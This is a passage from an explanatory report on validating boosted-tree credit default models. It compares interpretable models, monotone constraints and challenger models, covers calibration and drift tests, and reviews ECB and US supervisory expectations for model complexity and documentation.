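An EBM with pairwise interactions and a depth-2 XGBoost model have the same form but are fitted differently. Yang and colleagues prefer XGBoost because it fits single-variable curves and interactions together and can apply monotone constraints during training. In 2024 they wrote that users could adjust an EBM's curves only after training, which might introduce bias. On simulated data with a known formula, depth-2 XGBoost had an error of 0.509, against 0.603 for the EBM. On the Taiwanese credit card data both had an AUC of 0.774, so a credit validator has little reason to prefer one over the other.

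### Research from inside a bank's model risk department

Much of this work comes from Wells Fargo, including some from the department that oversees the bank's models. Most of the researchers on the Yang paper worked at the bank, but Agus Sudjianto, who has written widely on the subject, was by then at the software company H2O.ai. The papers include disclaimers that they do not represent the bank's views.

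In *Monotone Tree-Based GAMI Models by Adapting XGBoost*, Hu, Aramideh and colleagues (2023) combined these techniques. They first fit the curves, use the remaining errors to choose the most promising pairs of variables, and train a monotone XGBoost model that may combine only those pairs. They then sort the leaves into curves and charts and purify them. On simulated data, their model predicted about as well as an EBM, and only it was fully monotone. The true relationships in these tests were monotone, so the constraints had little chance to reduce accuracy.

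Their most useful finding for validators is that a monotone model can have charts that look non-monotone, because the guarantee applies to the sum of all terms. In the pair chart above, the value falls from +0.375 to −0.375 as card use rises among people who have never paid late. Read alone, the chart suggests that heavy card use makes these people safer, but in the full model their log-odds rise from −4.0 to −3.0. The validator has to add the card-use curve back before judging the direction.

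This may explain a puzzling result from Schwartz and colleagues. They trained an EBM on Lending Club loans, and one of its pair charts showed small loans to people with high salaries as riskier than large loans to people with low salaries. They concluded that interactions can contradict financial sense, and recommended using fewer variables. But the chart showed only the pair term, and the separate curves for loan amount and income sloped in the expected directions, so the model as a whole may well have ranked these borrowers sensibly.

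### Which scorecard checks come back

| Check | Monotone constraints alone | Shallow trees or an EBM |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for each variable | The developer must justify a direction, but not the cut-offs or combinations | The validator can question every curve and pair chart |
| Sign and size of each weight | Guaranteed sign, unknown size | Both readable, after adding the curve to its pair charts |
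| Statistical significance | Not restored | Not restored by the trees themselves; refitting on resampled data gives a rough range |
| Stability of weights | Not restored | The validator can lay the curves from different years over one another |
| Overlapping variables | A wrong sign cannot appear, so it cannot reveal the overlap | Oddly flat or reversed curves may reveal it |

Constraining the trees can hide overlap between variables. In a scorecard, overlap can show up as a weight with the wrong sign. A constraint instead flattens the variable's effect, and a reader may conclude that the variable doesn't matter.

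Shallow trees make faults visible but do not prevent them. A depth-2 model can still learn the phone promotion. One leaf adds 1.4 to the log-odds of new customers with balances above $1,150, and a leaf in another tree subtracts 1.4 for those with balances above $1,250. On the chart for credit history and opening balance, the promotion would appear as a narrow stripe, which the developer would then have to explain.

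The validator will see the stripe only if there are few enough charts to study. With 18 variables, a depth-2 model can have 18 curves and 153 pair charts. On the Taiwanese card data, Yang and colleagues' constrained model had 97 pair charts, so each variable appeared in about eleven of them on average. To learn how the prediction changes when one bill rises, a reader would have to combine one curve with about eleven charts. Hardly anyone could keep the whole model in mind, even though it passes the formal test of interpretability.

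Yang and colleagues therefore pruned the model by removing terms that added little to its predictions and refitting the sizes of the others. This left 15 curves and 24 pair charts, and the AUC stayed at about 0.772. However, the monotone guarantee applied to the original sum of terms, and refitting changes the size of each term separately, so the bank should test the direction of each constrained variable's effect again on the pruned model.

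### What monotone constraints cost

Koklev measured how much AUC falls when boosted trees are constrained, using five public datasets and three boosting libraries and giving the constrained and unconstrained models the same data and search over settings. The losses are relative, so a loss of 1% takes an AUC of 0.780 to about 0.772. He also trained XGBoost models with every constraint deliberately reversed.

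| Dataset | Records | Constrained variables | AUC loss, expected direction | AUC loss, reversed direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German loans | 1,000 | 4 of 20 | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 10,503 | 41 of 64 | 2.3% | about 4% |
| Taiwanese cards | 30,000 | 9 of 23 | 0.8% | 5.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 150,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 21.2% |
| Lending Club | about 1 million | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 9.7% |

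The German figures are too uncertain to distinguish from zero, because the test set had only 300 loans. On the two largest datasets, sensible constraints barely reduced performance. The largest loss across all three libraries was 2.9%, for LightGBM on the Polish companies.

Koklev suggests that the Polish result comes from constraining many variables with a moderate sample. That is plausible, but the evidence is a single dataset about companies. Another possible cause is that some of the 41 assumed directions are wrong. On the Polish data, reversed constraints reduced predictive performance less than twice as much as the expected ones did, compared with about a hundred times as much on Give Me Some Credit. Koklev advises developers to reconsider their constraints when the loss approaches that from reversed ones, and validators can easily run the same test.

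Constraining the trees can harm the PDs more than the ranking. On the Polish data, the Brier score (the average squared gap between the predicted PD and the outcome, 1 or 0) got about 13% worse, which would matter to a bank that used the model for provisions.

All these measures are averages, so they do not show which borrowers end up with higher or lower PDs. For example, a constraint on missed payments raises the PD of customers with four missed payments and may change few others. Alonso-Robisco and colleagues (2025) also imposed such constraints on credit models, but Koklev points out that earlier studies typically used only one or two datasets. A bank should list the applicants whose decisions change when it adds the constraints and check whether the changes make sense.

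### The price of a stricter rule

Predictive performance falls further when a bank requires every variable to move the predicted risk in only one direction. Tan (2026) compared increasingly strict rules on data from 458,913 American Express customers in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*. The competition metric used to score the models averages a measure of ranking with the share of defaulters found among the riskiest 4%, so it is not comparable with an AUC.

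An XGBoost model with access to 188 variables scored 0.783. When Tan kept only the 87 variables that could be given a direction, and constrained them all, the score fell by about 0.014. When he allowed only 15 summary variables, it fell by about 0.090. Most of the loss in the strictest version therefore seems to come from discarding information.

For example, month-to-month variation in a customer's balances and payments helps to predict default. But more variation does not necessarily mean more risk, so a strict rule that every input must have a fixed direction excludes it. Adding it back to the 15 summaries without a fixed direction improved the score by about 0.01.

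When Tan raised one input at a time, the unconstrained model's prediction moved against the expected direction in 9.1% to 15.2% of the tests, while the constrained models' predictions never did. Tan took the expected directions from the training data, so these movements contradicted patterns in that data.

The 2011 guidance, which is no longer in force, never mentioned monotonicity, although Tan describes it as a requirement of that guidance. A bank can apply monotonic constraints to the variables whose direction of effect it can justify and leave the rest unconstrained.

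### What shallow models cost

| Dataset | Readable model | Its AUC | AUC of an unrestricted or deeper XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese cards | Depth 1 | 0.772 | 0.776 |
| Taiwanese cards | Depth 2 | 0.774 | 0.776 |
| Simulated card applications | Depth 1 | 0.745 | 0.754 |
| Simulated card applications | Depth 2 | 0.754 | 0.754 |
| Lending Club | EBM | 0.674 | 0.669 |
| Home-equity credit lines | Points from one-split trees | 0.776 | 0.801 |

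The figures for the first two datasets come from Yang and colleagues. Their AUCs on the Taiwanese data varied by about 0.007 between random splits, which is more than the difference between any two models. On the simulated applications, adding pairwise interactions closed the whole gap, and deeper trees gave no further improvement.

Schwartz and colleagues also found that an EBM with 10 of the 87 variables predicted about as well as XGBoost with all of them. Adding as many as nine pair terms improved a measure of correct classification by at most 0.4%. They did not tune their XGBoost model much, which probably explains why the EBM beat it, and its AUC was only 0.003 above that of logistic regression.

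The home-equity result is the least favourable. Georgantas and Richiardi (2026), in *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores*, turn boosted one-split trees into a printed table of points that a person can add up by hand. Their table's AUC was 0.025 below XGBoost's and also below that of logistic regression, which reached 0.789. They tuned XGBoost's settings but kept their own fixed, and they used few cut-offs per variable. A finer table might have done better, but the best readable model in their test was still 0.012 below XGBoost.

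### Rudin's argument

In a 2019 paper, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged people to stop explaining black box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. She argued that an explanation that matched a black box everywhere could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. She also argued that accuracy does not require a black box, because on data with meaningful variables many different models usually predict about equally well, and one of them is likely to be readable. A bank that explains a black box therefore risks giving false explanations, often for no gain in accuracy.

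Her claim about explanations is too strong for boosted trees. TreeSHAP computes its attributions exactly, and software can describe a trained depth-2 model exactly in functional ANOVA form. For deeper models, an exact description is too long to read. On the Taiwanese data, Yang and colleagues' depth-3 model had about 265 three-variable terms in addition to its one- and two-variable terms. Attributions are short enough to read, but they leave out how the model treats similar applicants, as in the example of the two card-use models with the same Shapley value.

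Another reply is that interpretability is not a yes-or-no property, as Zachary Lipton argued in 2018. Koklev cites him for the point that different people need different kinds of interpretability. A model with 97 pair charts may satisfy a specialist who has a week to study them but not a credit committee. People don't always read readable charts carefully, either. Kaur and colleagues gave data scientists two tools, one of which displayed the curves of an interpretable additive model, and many participants overtrusted that one too.

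Readability also doesn't make a model sound, as the fully readable model built on the reviewers' flag showed.

The evidence from credit data mostly supports Rudin's claim about accuracy. Depth-2 models and EBMs scored within about 0.002 of deeper trees or beat them, and well-chosen constraints barely reduced accuracy on large samples. The home-equity data is an exception, and public datasets with 8 to 87 variables may understate how much deep trees would gain on a large bank's own records. A developer who proposes an unrestricted model should therefore also fit a constrained depth-2 version to the same bank loans, so that the validator can check what the extra depth adds and for which borrowers.

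## Outcome tests, challenger models and justified complexity

To find out what an unrestricted boosted tree adds, a validator has to compare its predictions, and those of a simpler model, with what borrowers later did. This comparison, called outcomes analysis, requires no theory of why people default, so it appeals to those who, like Google, want regulators to rely mainly on testing. It also reveals faults that explanations do not, such as the inflated PDs in Tiwari's model.

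### Unseen loans and later loans

An out-of-sample test uses loans from the same period as the training data that the developer set aside before training. An out-of-time test uses loans from a later period. The Federal Reserve mentions both among the tests developers may run. Back-testing also compares the model's predictions with actual outcomes, but after the bank has started using the model.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 80% of the card accounts opened from 2022 to 2024, then tests it on the other 20% and on accounts opened in 2025. The AUC is 0.81 on the training accounts, 0.78 on the held-out 20% and 0.76 on the 2025 accounts. The first drop is mostly overfitting, because the training and held-out accounts differ only by chance. The second drop comes from whatever changed between the periods, and reporting only the 0.78 would hide it.

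The out-of-sample test would not detect the effect of the old phone promotion, since the promotion's customers are in both samples. Suppose 40 other new customers have opening balances near $1,200 in 2025, so the model expects 8 defaults among them, and only 2 occur. If the PD of 20% were right, two or fewer defaults would occur in less than 1 in 100 such samples. But the full test covers 50,000 accounts with 2,000 defaults, so a shortfall of six is too small to notice in the totals. The validator has to test this group separately, and needs a reason to pick it.

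### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its PDs match the actual default rates. Banks usually check this by grade, a group of borrowers with similar PDs. If a grade has $n$ borrowers with a PD of $p$, and $D$ of them default, the validator can calculate

$$z = \frac{D - np}{\sqrt{np(1-p)}}$$

With 2,000 borrowers and a PD of 3%, the model predicts 60 defaults. If 78 occur, $z$ is 2.4. If the PD were correct, 78 or more defaults would occur in only about one year in 100, so the PD looks too low.

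This formula assumes that borrowers default independently, but a weak economy hurts many of them at once. If the true default rate of this grade varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points, the number of defaults has a standard deviation of about 18 instead of 7.6, and 78 defaults are not unusual. The validator can't tell from one year of results whether the model is wrong or the year was bad. Several years of results help, but the bank may have replaced the model by then.

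### Late defaults, refused applicants and missing recessions

A one-year PD for an account opened in December 2026 cannot be checked against the full outcome until December 2027. A bank that starts using a model in January 2027 could have trained it on accounts opened from 2022 to 2024 and tested it on accounts opened in 2025 at the latest. The bank cannot run the first complete back-test, on accounts opened in 2027, until the end of 2028. It can watch earlier signs, such as a missed payment in the first three months, but many people who miss one payment never default.

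A bank cannot observe whether the applicants it refuses would have defaulted. While the bank still used its scorecard, it approved people like the recent graduate who wanted to transfer $1,200, and saw that about 6% of them defaulted. Once the boosted tree gives all of them a PD of 20%, above the 8% cut-off, the bank refuses them and no longer collects the outcomes that would show the PD is wrong.

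A bank can get some of this evidence back by approving a small random sample of refused applicants. If it approves 200, 12% default and each default loses $6,000, the experiment costs about $144,000. That is a reasonable price for checking the refused population as a whole, but if one refusal in 200 comes from the graduate's group, the experiment will include about one person like her.

The data may also contain no recession. An out-of-time test on a calm year only shows how the model performs in calm conditions, and the flat predictions of trees outside their training range suggest that it could do badly in a severe downturn. Newer kinds of data may help. *Machine Learning for Credit risk* (Di Biasi, Gnutti and colleagues, 2022) describes a model for small businesses that uses payments into and out of their bank accounts. The score from this part of the model stayed stable in 2019 and worsened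 quickly during the Covid-19 lockdown, before the bank could have counted defaults, though this doesn't show that the resulting PDs were at the right level.

### Drift

The European Central Bank's *ECB guide to internal models* (2026) defines model drift as a change in a model's performance over time. Drift can happen because the mix of borrowers changes, or because the same fact about a borrower comes to imply a different level of risk. For example, heavy card use may become a weaker sign of trouble if many people start paying all their bills by card.

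Banks can measure a change in the mix immediately, usually with the population stability index (PSI). If $e_i$ is the share of borrowers in score band $i$ when the bank built the model, and $a_i$ is the share now, then

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\,\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

Suppose the low-risk, middle and high-risk bands held 50%, 30% and 20% of applicants at the start and hold 40%, 30% and 30% now. The PSI is 0.06, and a common rule of thumb treats any shift below 0.1 as minor. Yet the share of high-risk applicants has risen by half, which a lending manager would want to know.

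The index doesn't change if the mix stays the same but heavy card users start to default less often. The bank can detect that kind of drift only from the defaults, so it finds out a year or more late. The problem is worse for a boosted tree than for a scorecard, because the tree may depend on how several facts combine in a small group, and any of those combinations can go out of date while the overall scores look normal.

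### What a challenger model is for

A challenger model is an alternative that a bank builds to test the model it proposes to use. The bank can compare the two to check the proposed model's predictions and to judge whether its extra complexity is justified.

To check predictions, the validator scores the same applicants with both models and studies the largest disagreements. The bank's scorecard gives the graduate a PD of about 6% and the boosted tree gives her 20%, a difference of 1.4 in the log-odds. If the validator sorts all applicants by this difference, she and the other new customers with balances near $1,200 should appear near the top. The validator does not need SHAP values or a prior suspicion about the promotion. This is probably the easiest way to find the patterns that a boosted tree has and a scorecard lacks.

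Comparing a model with a challenger can reveal only faults that the two don't share. If both use a flag set by the bank's reviewers, they will agree, and both will fail when the reviewers stop setting it. When the models disagree about a group of borrowers, the comparison doesn't show which is right, so the validator still has to investigate that group.

Di Biasi and colleagues describe a challenger that a large European bank's validation unit built for a model of retail customers' PDs. Part of the bank's model used XGBoost on current-account transactions, so the validators also used XGBoost to make the results comparable. They varied the learning rate, the number and depth of trees and other settings, and randomly sampled variables and borrowers to reduce overfitting. They also tried several importance thresholds for dropping variables. For the final challenger, they looked for balanced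 performance on training and test data, fewer variables, and variables that users would find intuitive.

The two models' ratings were mostly within one grade of each other, and the challenger ranked borrowers only marginally better. The researchers conclude that this supported the developers' choices. The comparison shows that the result did not depend on a lucky combination of settings, but it is weaker evidence for the choice of XGBoost or of the data, because the challenger used both. The researchers acknowledge this tension, noting that a full challenge would have overturned the bank's whole framework and made the results impossible to compare. The validators also had little time, since they had to learn the bank's model, test it and build their own before the bank filed its final application with the supervisor.

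To test whether a model's complexity is justified, the validator needs to compare it with a much simpler challenger that has been given a fair chance. *Relational Graph Modeling for Credit Default Prediction* trains LightGBM and a logistic regression on the same variables and the same five splits of the data. That is a good start, but identical inputs still favour the trees, which find their own cut-offs and combinations, whereas a logistic regression on raw numbers fits only straight-line effects on the log-odds. A scorecard developer would first band the variables and split customers into groups.

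The researchers also used the validation part of each split to decide when LightGBM should stop adding trees, so an AUC measured on that part would be slightly too high.

Some challengers fall between a scorecard and a full boosted tree. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) describes penalised logistic tree regression, a 2022 method that adds nonlinear effects from small trees to a logistic regression as extra terms. The constrained depth-2 trees of the previous section are another option, and they are the hardest challenger for an unrestricted model to beat because they lose little accuracy on large samples.

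### How much boosted trees gain over logistic regression

In the most quoted benchmark, from 2015, Lessmann and colleagues compared 41 classifiers on several credit datasets. Ensemble methods, which combine many models, beat logistic regression by 0.03 to 0.05 in AUC, according to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*. Newer comparisons give a wider range.

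| Data | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Gain in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several credit datasets (2015) | | | 0.03 to 0.05, for ensembles in general |
| About 500,000 small businesses at one bank (2022) | | | about 0.025 |
| Home-equity credit lines (2026) | 0.789 | 0.801 | 0.012 |
| Lending Club (2025) | 0.666 | 0.669 | 0.003 |

The two lowest rows come from Georgantas and Richiardi and from Schwartz and colleagues, who barely tuned their XGBoost model. For small businesses, Di Biasi and colleagues report the accuracy ratio, which equals twice the AUC minus one, so a rise of five points in the ratio is a rise of 0.025 in the AUC. They give the increase as 5% without specifying whether they mean points. If the increase is relative, the gain in AUC is smaller.

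Their study is the most informative of the four because it separates the effect of new data from the effect of the algorithm. Adding new data, such as account transactions, to a model built on traditional data raised the accuracy ratio by 5% with traditional methods. Processing the same data with machine learning raised it by another 5%. A bank that compares an old scorecard on old data with a boosted tree on new data would attribute both gains to the tree.

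*Interpretable Credit Default Prediction with Ensemble Learning and SHAP* (2025) reports larger gains, with LightGBM beating logistic regression by 0.04 to 0.06 on each of three performance measures. But poor preparation of the logistic regression can easily produce a gap that large, and the choice of software can matter nearly as much as the choice of method. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Credit Risk Assessment using Machine Learning* (2025), LightGBM had an AUC of 0.720 and XGBoost 0.703. The 0.017 difference between these two boosted-tree libraries is larger than the gain over logistic regression on the home-equity data.

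The same study praises LightGBM for classifying 90.07% of loan requests correctly. Its other figures imply that about 8% of the borrowers defaulted, so predicting repayment for everybody would have been right about 92% of the time. LightGBM identified only 14% of the defaulters. Validators should therefore ignore accuracy when evaluating default models.

Boosted trees usually rank borrowers better than logistic regression, but the advantage ranges from almost nothing to about 0.05, and a bank can't determine from published studies where its own portfolio falls in that range. Banks seem to know this, since logistic regression is still the standard method in regulated retail lending, according to the 2026 paper on thin-file borrowers.

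### What a lower default rate is worth

An AUC gain of 0.01 means little to a lending manager, so a validator should convert it into money. Suppose a bank's scorecard and its proposed boosted tree would each approve 100,000 applicants, and 4.0% of the scorecard's approvals would default, compared with 3.7% of the tree's. The tree would lead to 300 fewer defaults, which would save $1.8 million at a loss of $6,000 per default.

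The difference could be partly luck. If the two groups were separate samples, its standard error would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.040 \times 0.960}{100{,}000} + \frac{0.037 \times 0.963}{100{,}000}} = 0.00086$$

or 0.086 percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.13 to 0.47 points, and the saving from $0.8 million to $2.8 million. In a pilot with 5,000 applicants per model, the standard error would be 0.38 points, larger than the difference itself, and the bank would learn almost nothing.

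In practice, the two models approve mostly the same people. Suppose both approve 90,000 applicants, of whom 3,100 default. The scorecard alone approves another 10,000, with 900 defaults, and the tree alone approves a different 10,000, with 600. The shared applicants produce the same losses under either model, so the whole saving comes from the 20,000 on whom the models disagree. This narrows the interval for the saving to between $1.4 million and $2.2 million.

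The bank has never lent to half of them, the 10,000 that only the tree would approve, because it was using the scorecard. The figure of 600 defaults is therefore an estimate. If their true default rate is 9%, the saving is zero. The interval doesn't include this possibility because it accounts only for random variation.

The saving also has to survive in later years.

| | Defaults among the scorecard's own 10,000 | Defaults among the tree's own 10,000 | Saving |
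|---|---|---|---|
| Test year | 900 | 600 | $1.8 million |
| Later year, after some patterns have faded | 900 | 800 | $0.6 million |
| Recession that doubles defaults in the first group and triples them in the second | 1,800 | 1,800 | none |

The recession row is a guess, like the others, but it is worrying because the tree may have approved its own 10,000 on patterns that held only in good years. A scorecard can have the same fault. The tree's group could equally prove more resilient, and the bank can't know without data from a recession.

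The bank must also subtract the cost of complexity. Di Biasi and colleagues had to hire specialists, invest in computer systems and develop a separate validation framework. If such costs came to $0.7 million a year, the boosted tree would earn $1.1 million in the test year and lose $0.1 million in the later one. A validator can reasonably ask for this calculation before accepting that a model needs to be complex.

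### How European supervisors came to ask for justified complexity

In Europe, supervisors consider whether complexity is justified when they review capital models. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts detailed rules for EU banks, began with a *Discussion paper on machine learning for IRB models* to set out how such models could coexist with the EU's capital rules. One response to the paper reported that several banks had finished or were developing machine-learning models but were waiting for guidance, or for the first approvals, before risking the investment.

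In its *Response to discussion on machine learning for IRB models*, the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo said it already used XGBoost for parts of its PD models, after comparing it with logistic regression. It asked supervisors to give due weight to better performance and not to demand redundant tests.

The EBA published its report on the consultation in August 2023. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say the EBA advises banks to balance performance against explainability by avoiding unnecessary complexity. They suggest that supervisors could require developers to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one by showing how much better it performs than challenger models in scenarios with substantially different inputs.

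The ECB, which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, turned this general idea into detailed expectations. In July 2025 it added a section on machine learning to its guide to internal models, to ensure that such models are adequately explainable and "that their performance justifies their complexity" (*ECB publishes revised guide to internal models*, 2025). The June 2026 version kept the section. Much depends on internal models, which the large banks used for about 60% of their risk-weighted credit exposures in mid-2024.

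The ECB says its guide adds nothing to EU law, and a bank may comply in other ways. But a bank needs the ECB's permission to use a capital model, so it has much less room to disregard the guide than a US bank has to disregard the 2026 guidance.

### What the ECB guide asks for

The ECB counts a model as machine learning if it has many parameters, can represent highly nonlinear relationships or needs a lot of data, and offers limited explainability. Boosted trees clearly meet this definition, while logistic regression does not. This alone makes the ECB more likely to class a boosted-tree model as material, which means more reporting to management and more validation. The ECB also generally treats a switch from a mostly traditional model to a mostly machine-learning one as a material change, which needs its approval.

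The bank should justify its model's complexity and avoid complexity it doesn't need, weighing it against the gain in performance and other benefits, such as more efficient decisions. Validators should assess whether the complexity is justified. The ECB sets no minimum gain in AUC, but it wants stronger justification when a model has many input variables, and expects the bank to ask its business experts whether each variable makes economic sense.

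The model for small businesses illustrates a reasonable decision, although it predates the guide. Also using machine learning to combine the model's parts into a final score would have raised the accuracy ratio by another 1%, but the bank declined because it was already satisfied with the earlier gains.

Validators should pay particular attention to out-of-sample and out-of-time results. The test sample should be independent of the data the developer used to train the model and choose its settings. A test sample that the developer used to choose between 200 combinations of settings would not be independent.

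The ECB also warns about using the same sample to train the model and then to set the PD of each grade. Boosted trees fit their training data more closely than they fit new borrowers. Suppose 0.5% of training customers in the safest grade defaulted, but the rate among new customers with the same scores is 0.9%. If the grade has 500,000 new customers, the bank expects 2,500 defaults and gets 4,500. In the riskiest grade the PD is too high, since some training customers landed there only because they happened to default. The two errors partly cancel, so total expected defaults can look right. The simplest remedy is to set the PDs on loans not used in training.

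**Randomness.** The bank should be able to reproduce the model exactly, so it should store the random seeds and, where it matters, the order of the training records. The ECB names boosting as a method whose result can depend on this order. Validators should also check how stable the results are when the random choices, the settings or the method change, because a stored seed reproduces only one of the possible results. The earlier applicant's PD ranged from 6.9% to 9.1% across five seeds.

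**Explanation tools.** Where the relationship between inputs and output is not straightforward, the ECB expects banks to use explainability tools to show that their PDs are plausible and intuitive, as the capital rules require. The tools should explain individual predictions as well as the whole model, including how its output changes with each variable. The explanations should be robust, accurate and actionable. An actionable explanation could, for example, help a credit officer decide whether to override a rating.

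Validators should analyse the explanation tools at least once a year, including whether the bank chose suitable ones. For SHAP, they could check which software version the bank uses, whether the reference sample has changed, and whether the same variables rank highest with a new sample. The bank must also document the tools' weaknesses. These requirements are more careful than the 2026 US guidance, which mentions "interpretability measures" only briefly, but the tools can still make a faulty model look plausible.

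The ECB also connects explanations with outcomes. It says validators should use explainability tools to find where a model doesn't work, why its performance has fallen, and why its PDs differ from actual default rates. Used this way, the tools explain errors that outcome tests have already found.

The ECB says a bank should question a model's design, and especially its complexity, if credit officers override its ratings too often or with poor justifications. The bank should also measure, if it can, whether the overrides improve the ratings. If a model updates itself automatically, the bank has to justify this, monitor the model for drift, and prevent small updates from adding up to a material change that the ECB never approved.

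### Capital models that supervisors have approved

At least one machine-learning capital model has passed this kind of review. Di Biasi and colleagues report that the ECB approved the small-business model in May 2021 and that the bank was using it to calculate capital. They don't name the bank, but two of them worked at Intesa Sanpaolo, which told the EBA that its supervisor had validated such a model in 2021. In 2022, Intesa was waiting for a decision on a second model, for retail customers.

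The approved model uses machine learning cautiously. It keeps traditional parts for financial statements and credit registers, and uses decision trees, random forests and gradient boosting only for some of the new data. The bank ran a logistic regression on the same inputs as a benchmark, and used SHAP, LIME and partial dependence plots to show that the estimates were plausible. The approval shows that supervisors will accept boosted trees inside a capital model, but not that they would accept a single tree ensemble that calculates every borrower's PD from all the data.

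Since 1 October 2026, banks have been able to introduce material changes to credit models shortly after filing a complete application, if their own control staff credibly confirm that the model meets the rules (*ECB streamlines how it supervises banks' internal models*, 2026). Until the ECB has inspected the new model on site, the bank's risk weights, which determine how much capital each loan requires, can't fall below 98% of the current ones.

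Suppose a bank has €10 billion of loans with an average risk weight of 50%, and a new model would lower it to 40%. With a minimum capital ratio of 8%, the requirement would fall from €400 million to €320 million, but the floor keeps it at €392 million until the inspection. The ECB can still insist on inspecting sensitive cases first, and has not said whether a switch to machine learning counts as one. When a boosted tree replaces a scorecard, the new procedure relies much more on the bank's own validators, who may be the only people to examine the model before the bank uses it.

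### Should supervisors let better but less explainable models through?

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues go further, suggesting that supervisors could allow complex models that don't fully meet explainability standards if they perform "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. The shortfall would have to be limited, and the supervisor would consider how risky the use is. Banks would have to provide safeguards such as frequent stability tests (some by third parties), closer human oversight, and "circuit breakers" that stop the model automatically in extreme situations. If a model could do serious harm, the bank would have to be ready to stop using it as soon as a flaw appeared.

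For capital models, they suggest a compromise in which supervisors could allow less explainable models only for some types of loan, or apply a stricter output floor to them. Under the Basel III output floor, a bank's total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of the amount given by the standard formula, even if its own models produce a lower figure. The proposal would raise that percentage for less explainable models. If the standard formula gives a portfolio an average risk weight of 75% and the bank's model gives 40%, an 85% floor would raise the model's average to about 64%.

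The case for the waiver is that refusing a better model also does harm. If a bank predicts default less well than it could, it lends to people who can't repay and refuses others who could. Di Biasi and colleagues add that banks compete with lenders who face no such rules, and that supervision loses credibility if the models banks trust internally diverge from those they use for capital. These are reasonable points, though two of those researchers worked at a bank with such models and another at a company that sells credit data and scores.

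The main difficulty is showing that a model is unambiguously better. The evidence has to come from outcome tests, but capital exists for unusually bad years, and most test data contain few such years or none. A safeguard such as a circuit breaker can react to strange inputs or a sudden jump in PDs, but if a model underestimates risk without either sign, the breaker won't trip until the defaults arrive a year later. Stopping the model also requires a replacement, so the bank would have to keep a scorecard validated and ready to run.

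A stricter floor limits the damage to capital if the PDs are too low. It does not protect provisions, prices or lending decisions that use the same PDs. It also removes much of the bank's reward for a better model, which was one of the reasons to allow the model.

The case for refusing deeper boosted trees is stronger for capital models, because in credit data readable ones usually rank borrowers almost as well. Banks could justify an exception for the few portfolios where deeper trees improve the ranking more.

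The waiver is easier to defend for loan approvals. A bank that approves applicants with a boosted tree can cap the number it accepts whom the scorecard would have rejected, wait for a year of outcomes from them, and raise the cap only if they default as rarely as the tree predicted. At the default rates above, ten thousand such loans would lose $3.6 million if the tree is right and $5.4 million if these applicants are no better than the ones they replace. The bank bears those losses itself and learns how often these applicants default, which no test on its past loans could show.

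## Documentation, conditions of use and sign-off

Banks normally set conditions of use, such as a cap on the number of applicants a boosted tree may accept, at sign-off. Sign-off is the formal decision on whether the business may use a model and for what. A committee of senior managers, or a single executive for less important models, decides based on the validator's report. The usual outcomes are approval, approval with conditions, and refusal.

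The US agencies leave the details to each bank. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC said a model with significant deficiencies should stay out of use, or operate under very tight constraints, until the bank had resolved them. They also wanted the staff who control model risk to have the authority to restrict a model's use, and the business unit's "model owner" to answer for its performance. The 2026 guidance names neither role. If the head of card lending owns the model and also chairs the committee that approves it, the decision rests with the person who has the most to gain from approval. It is safer for the owner to accept the conditions in writing and for someone outside the lending business to decide.

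US supervisors review how a bank manages its models and don't usually approve individual lending models. For a capital model, the bank needs its supervisor's permission as well as its own sign-off. A bank could therefore start approving loans with a boosted tree as soon as its committee agreed, but would need the supervisor's permission before using the same PDs to set capital.

### Two standards for documentation

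Committee members rarely examine the model themselves, so they depend on what developers and validators have written. Under the 2011 standard, documentation had to be detailed enough that "parties unfamiliar with a model can understand how the model operates", along with its limitations and key assumptions. The two agencies also wanted managers to record why they had chosen the model. Validators had to write a clear summary of its purpose, the main results and the major limitations.

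The 2026 guidance from the Federal Reserve and the other agencies covers documentation in two sentences. The agencies say that adequate documentation helps a bank keep operating, track recommendations and exceptions, and manage repairs to a model. They don't say who should be able to understand it, so a bank could decide that notes only the developer can follow are adequate. However, they also describe the validation of conceptual soundness as "assessing and documenting" the model's design, and a validator can still cite that passage when the documentation is too thin.

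Banks with foreign subsidiaries have less discretion over documentation. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found that the national guidelines they reviewed call for documentation of a model's theory, assumptions, logic, specifications and limitations. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority also expects banks to explain a model's merits and limitations to its users.

### What the file for a boosted tree should hold

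A record of how the developers built the model and how it behaves is shorter and more useful than a printout of its trees, which would not meet the 2011 standard. At 50 leaves to a page, a model with 32,000 leaves fills 640 pages, and someone unfamiliar with the model who read them all would still not know why the bank trusted it.

| Part of the file | What to record | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
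| Data | Source tables, extraction dates, loan periods, definition of default | Could another team extract the same accounts? |
| Exclusions | The number of accounts dropped, with the reason and default rate for each group | Did the developers remove bad loans without noticing? |
| Variables | Where each comes from, why it is there, its expected direction | Will the bank have this fact when somebody applies? |
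| Search for settings | The values tried, the number of combinations, the loans used to compare them | Did the test loans influence the choice? |
| Randomness | Seeds, order of the training records, number of processor threads | Does retraining produce the same trees? |
| Software | Versions of every library, and the saved model with its checksum (a short code that changes if the file does) | Is the model in use the one the validator tested? |
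| Rescaling | The method for adjusting PDs after training, and the loans used for it | Which PD does the bank compare with its cut-off? |
| Explanations | Version of SHAP, reference sample, output scale | Could someone recompute the reasons in an old refusal letter? |
| Known limits | Ranges without data, groups with unreliable PDs, missing recessions | When should a person decide instead? |

The number of threads can affect the model. A computer that divides the work differently can add the same numbers in a different order, which can cause a tiny rounding difference. That difference can change which of two nearly equal splits the algorithm chooses, and every later tree may then change.

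### One model from submission to decision

Suppose a bank with $10 billion of card balances wants to approve applicants using a LightGBM model instead of its scorecard. The developers trained 500 trees on 400,000 accounts, of which 16,000 defaulted. The model has an AUC of 0.784 on later loans.

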